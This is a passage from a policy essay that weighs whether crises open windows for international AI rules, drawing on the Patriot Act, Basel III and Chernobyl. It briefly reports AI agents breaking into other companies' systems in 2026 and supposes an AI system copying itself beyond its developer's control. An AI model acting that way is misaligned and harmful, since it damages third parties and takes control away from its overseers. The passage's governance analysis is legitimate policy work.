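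This is sensible advice, though a few cases can't establish what makes a crisis productive. When the pandemic began, the World Health Organization was over seventy years old and had binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The researchers answer that it was too weak, which is plausible, but one could say that of any institution after it has failed.

After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, an open letter, a voluntary accord and several proposals followed, but no binding international rule. That fits the researchers' argument, since the harm fell on a few companies and no major power except the United States had much reason to feel threatened. It also suggests that a crisis would have to be much worse to open the window they describe.

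### Hasty rules, national responses and harm that nobody can repair

Governments in a hurry write bad laws, and a unanimity rule also makes those laws hard to change. Suppose the five governments react to the hospital attack by requiring exactly 80 days of testing. A year later the danger has passed, and each government has returned to its earlier preference. Four now think 80 days is too long, but E, which wants 90, can veto any cut.

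An expiry date would help, but only to a limited extent. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks and set an expiry date for sixteen of the act's surveillance powers, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

The people who write rules in a crisis are mostly those who already have power. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the new banking rules. An AI crisis could have the same result, with countries that have frontier labs writing the rules for countries that don't.

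Governments may also not cooperate at all. In the eurozone crisis, every member had something to lose if the currency failed, while in the refugee crisis, some had little to lose by refusing to help. By that comparison, an AI failure that froze payments in New York, London and Shanghai on the same day could lead governments to cooperate. If a Chinese model damaged only American power stations, the United States would be more likely to retaliate or ban Chinese models than to propose a treaty.

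Speed is a harder problem. Governments adopted the first conventions after Chernobyl within five months, but the Basel III rules came more than two years after the worst of the financial crisis, and banks had years more to comply. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become between 11 and 64 times longer during two years of negotiations. By the time governments finished a good rule for the kind of model that caused the crisis, that kind of model could be out of use.

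Some harms also leave no chance to learn from them. People can restart a payment system, but they can't recall an engineered virus, and they may not be able to shut down an AI system that has copied itself beyond its developer's control. Waiting for a crisis therefore makes sense only if a smaller disaster comes before a very large one, which nobody can guarantee.

Preparation takes little effort by comparison, and it doesn't need everyone's consent. A few willing governments could draft a testing treaty now, with an expiry date and an agency that can adjust the details. They would still need the United States to sign the treaty after a disaster, which would be more likely if American officials had helped write it.
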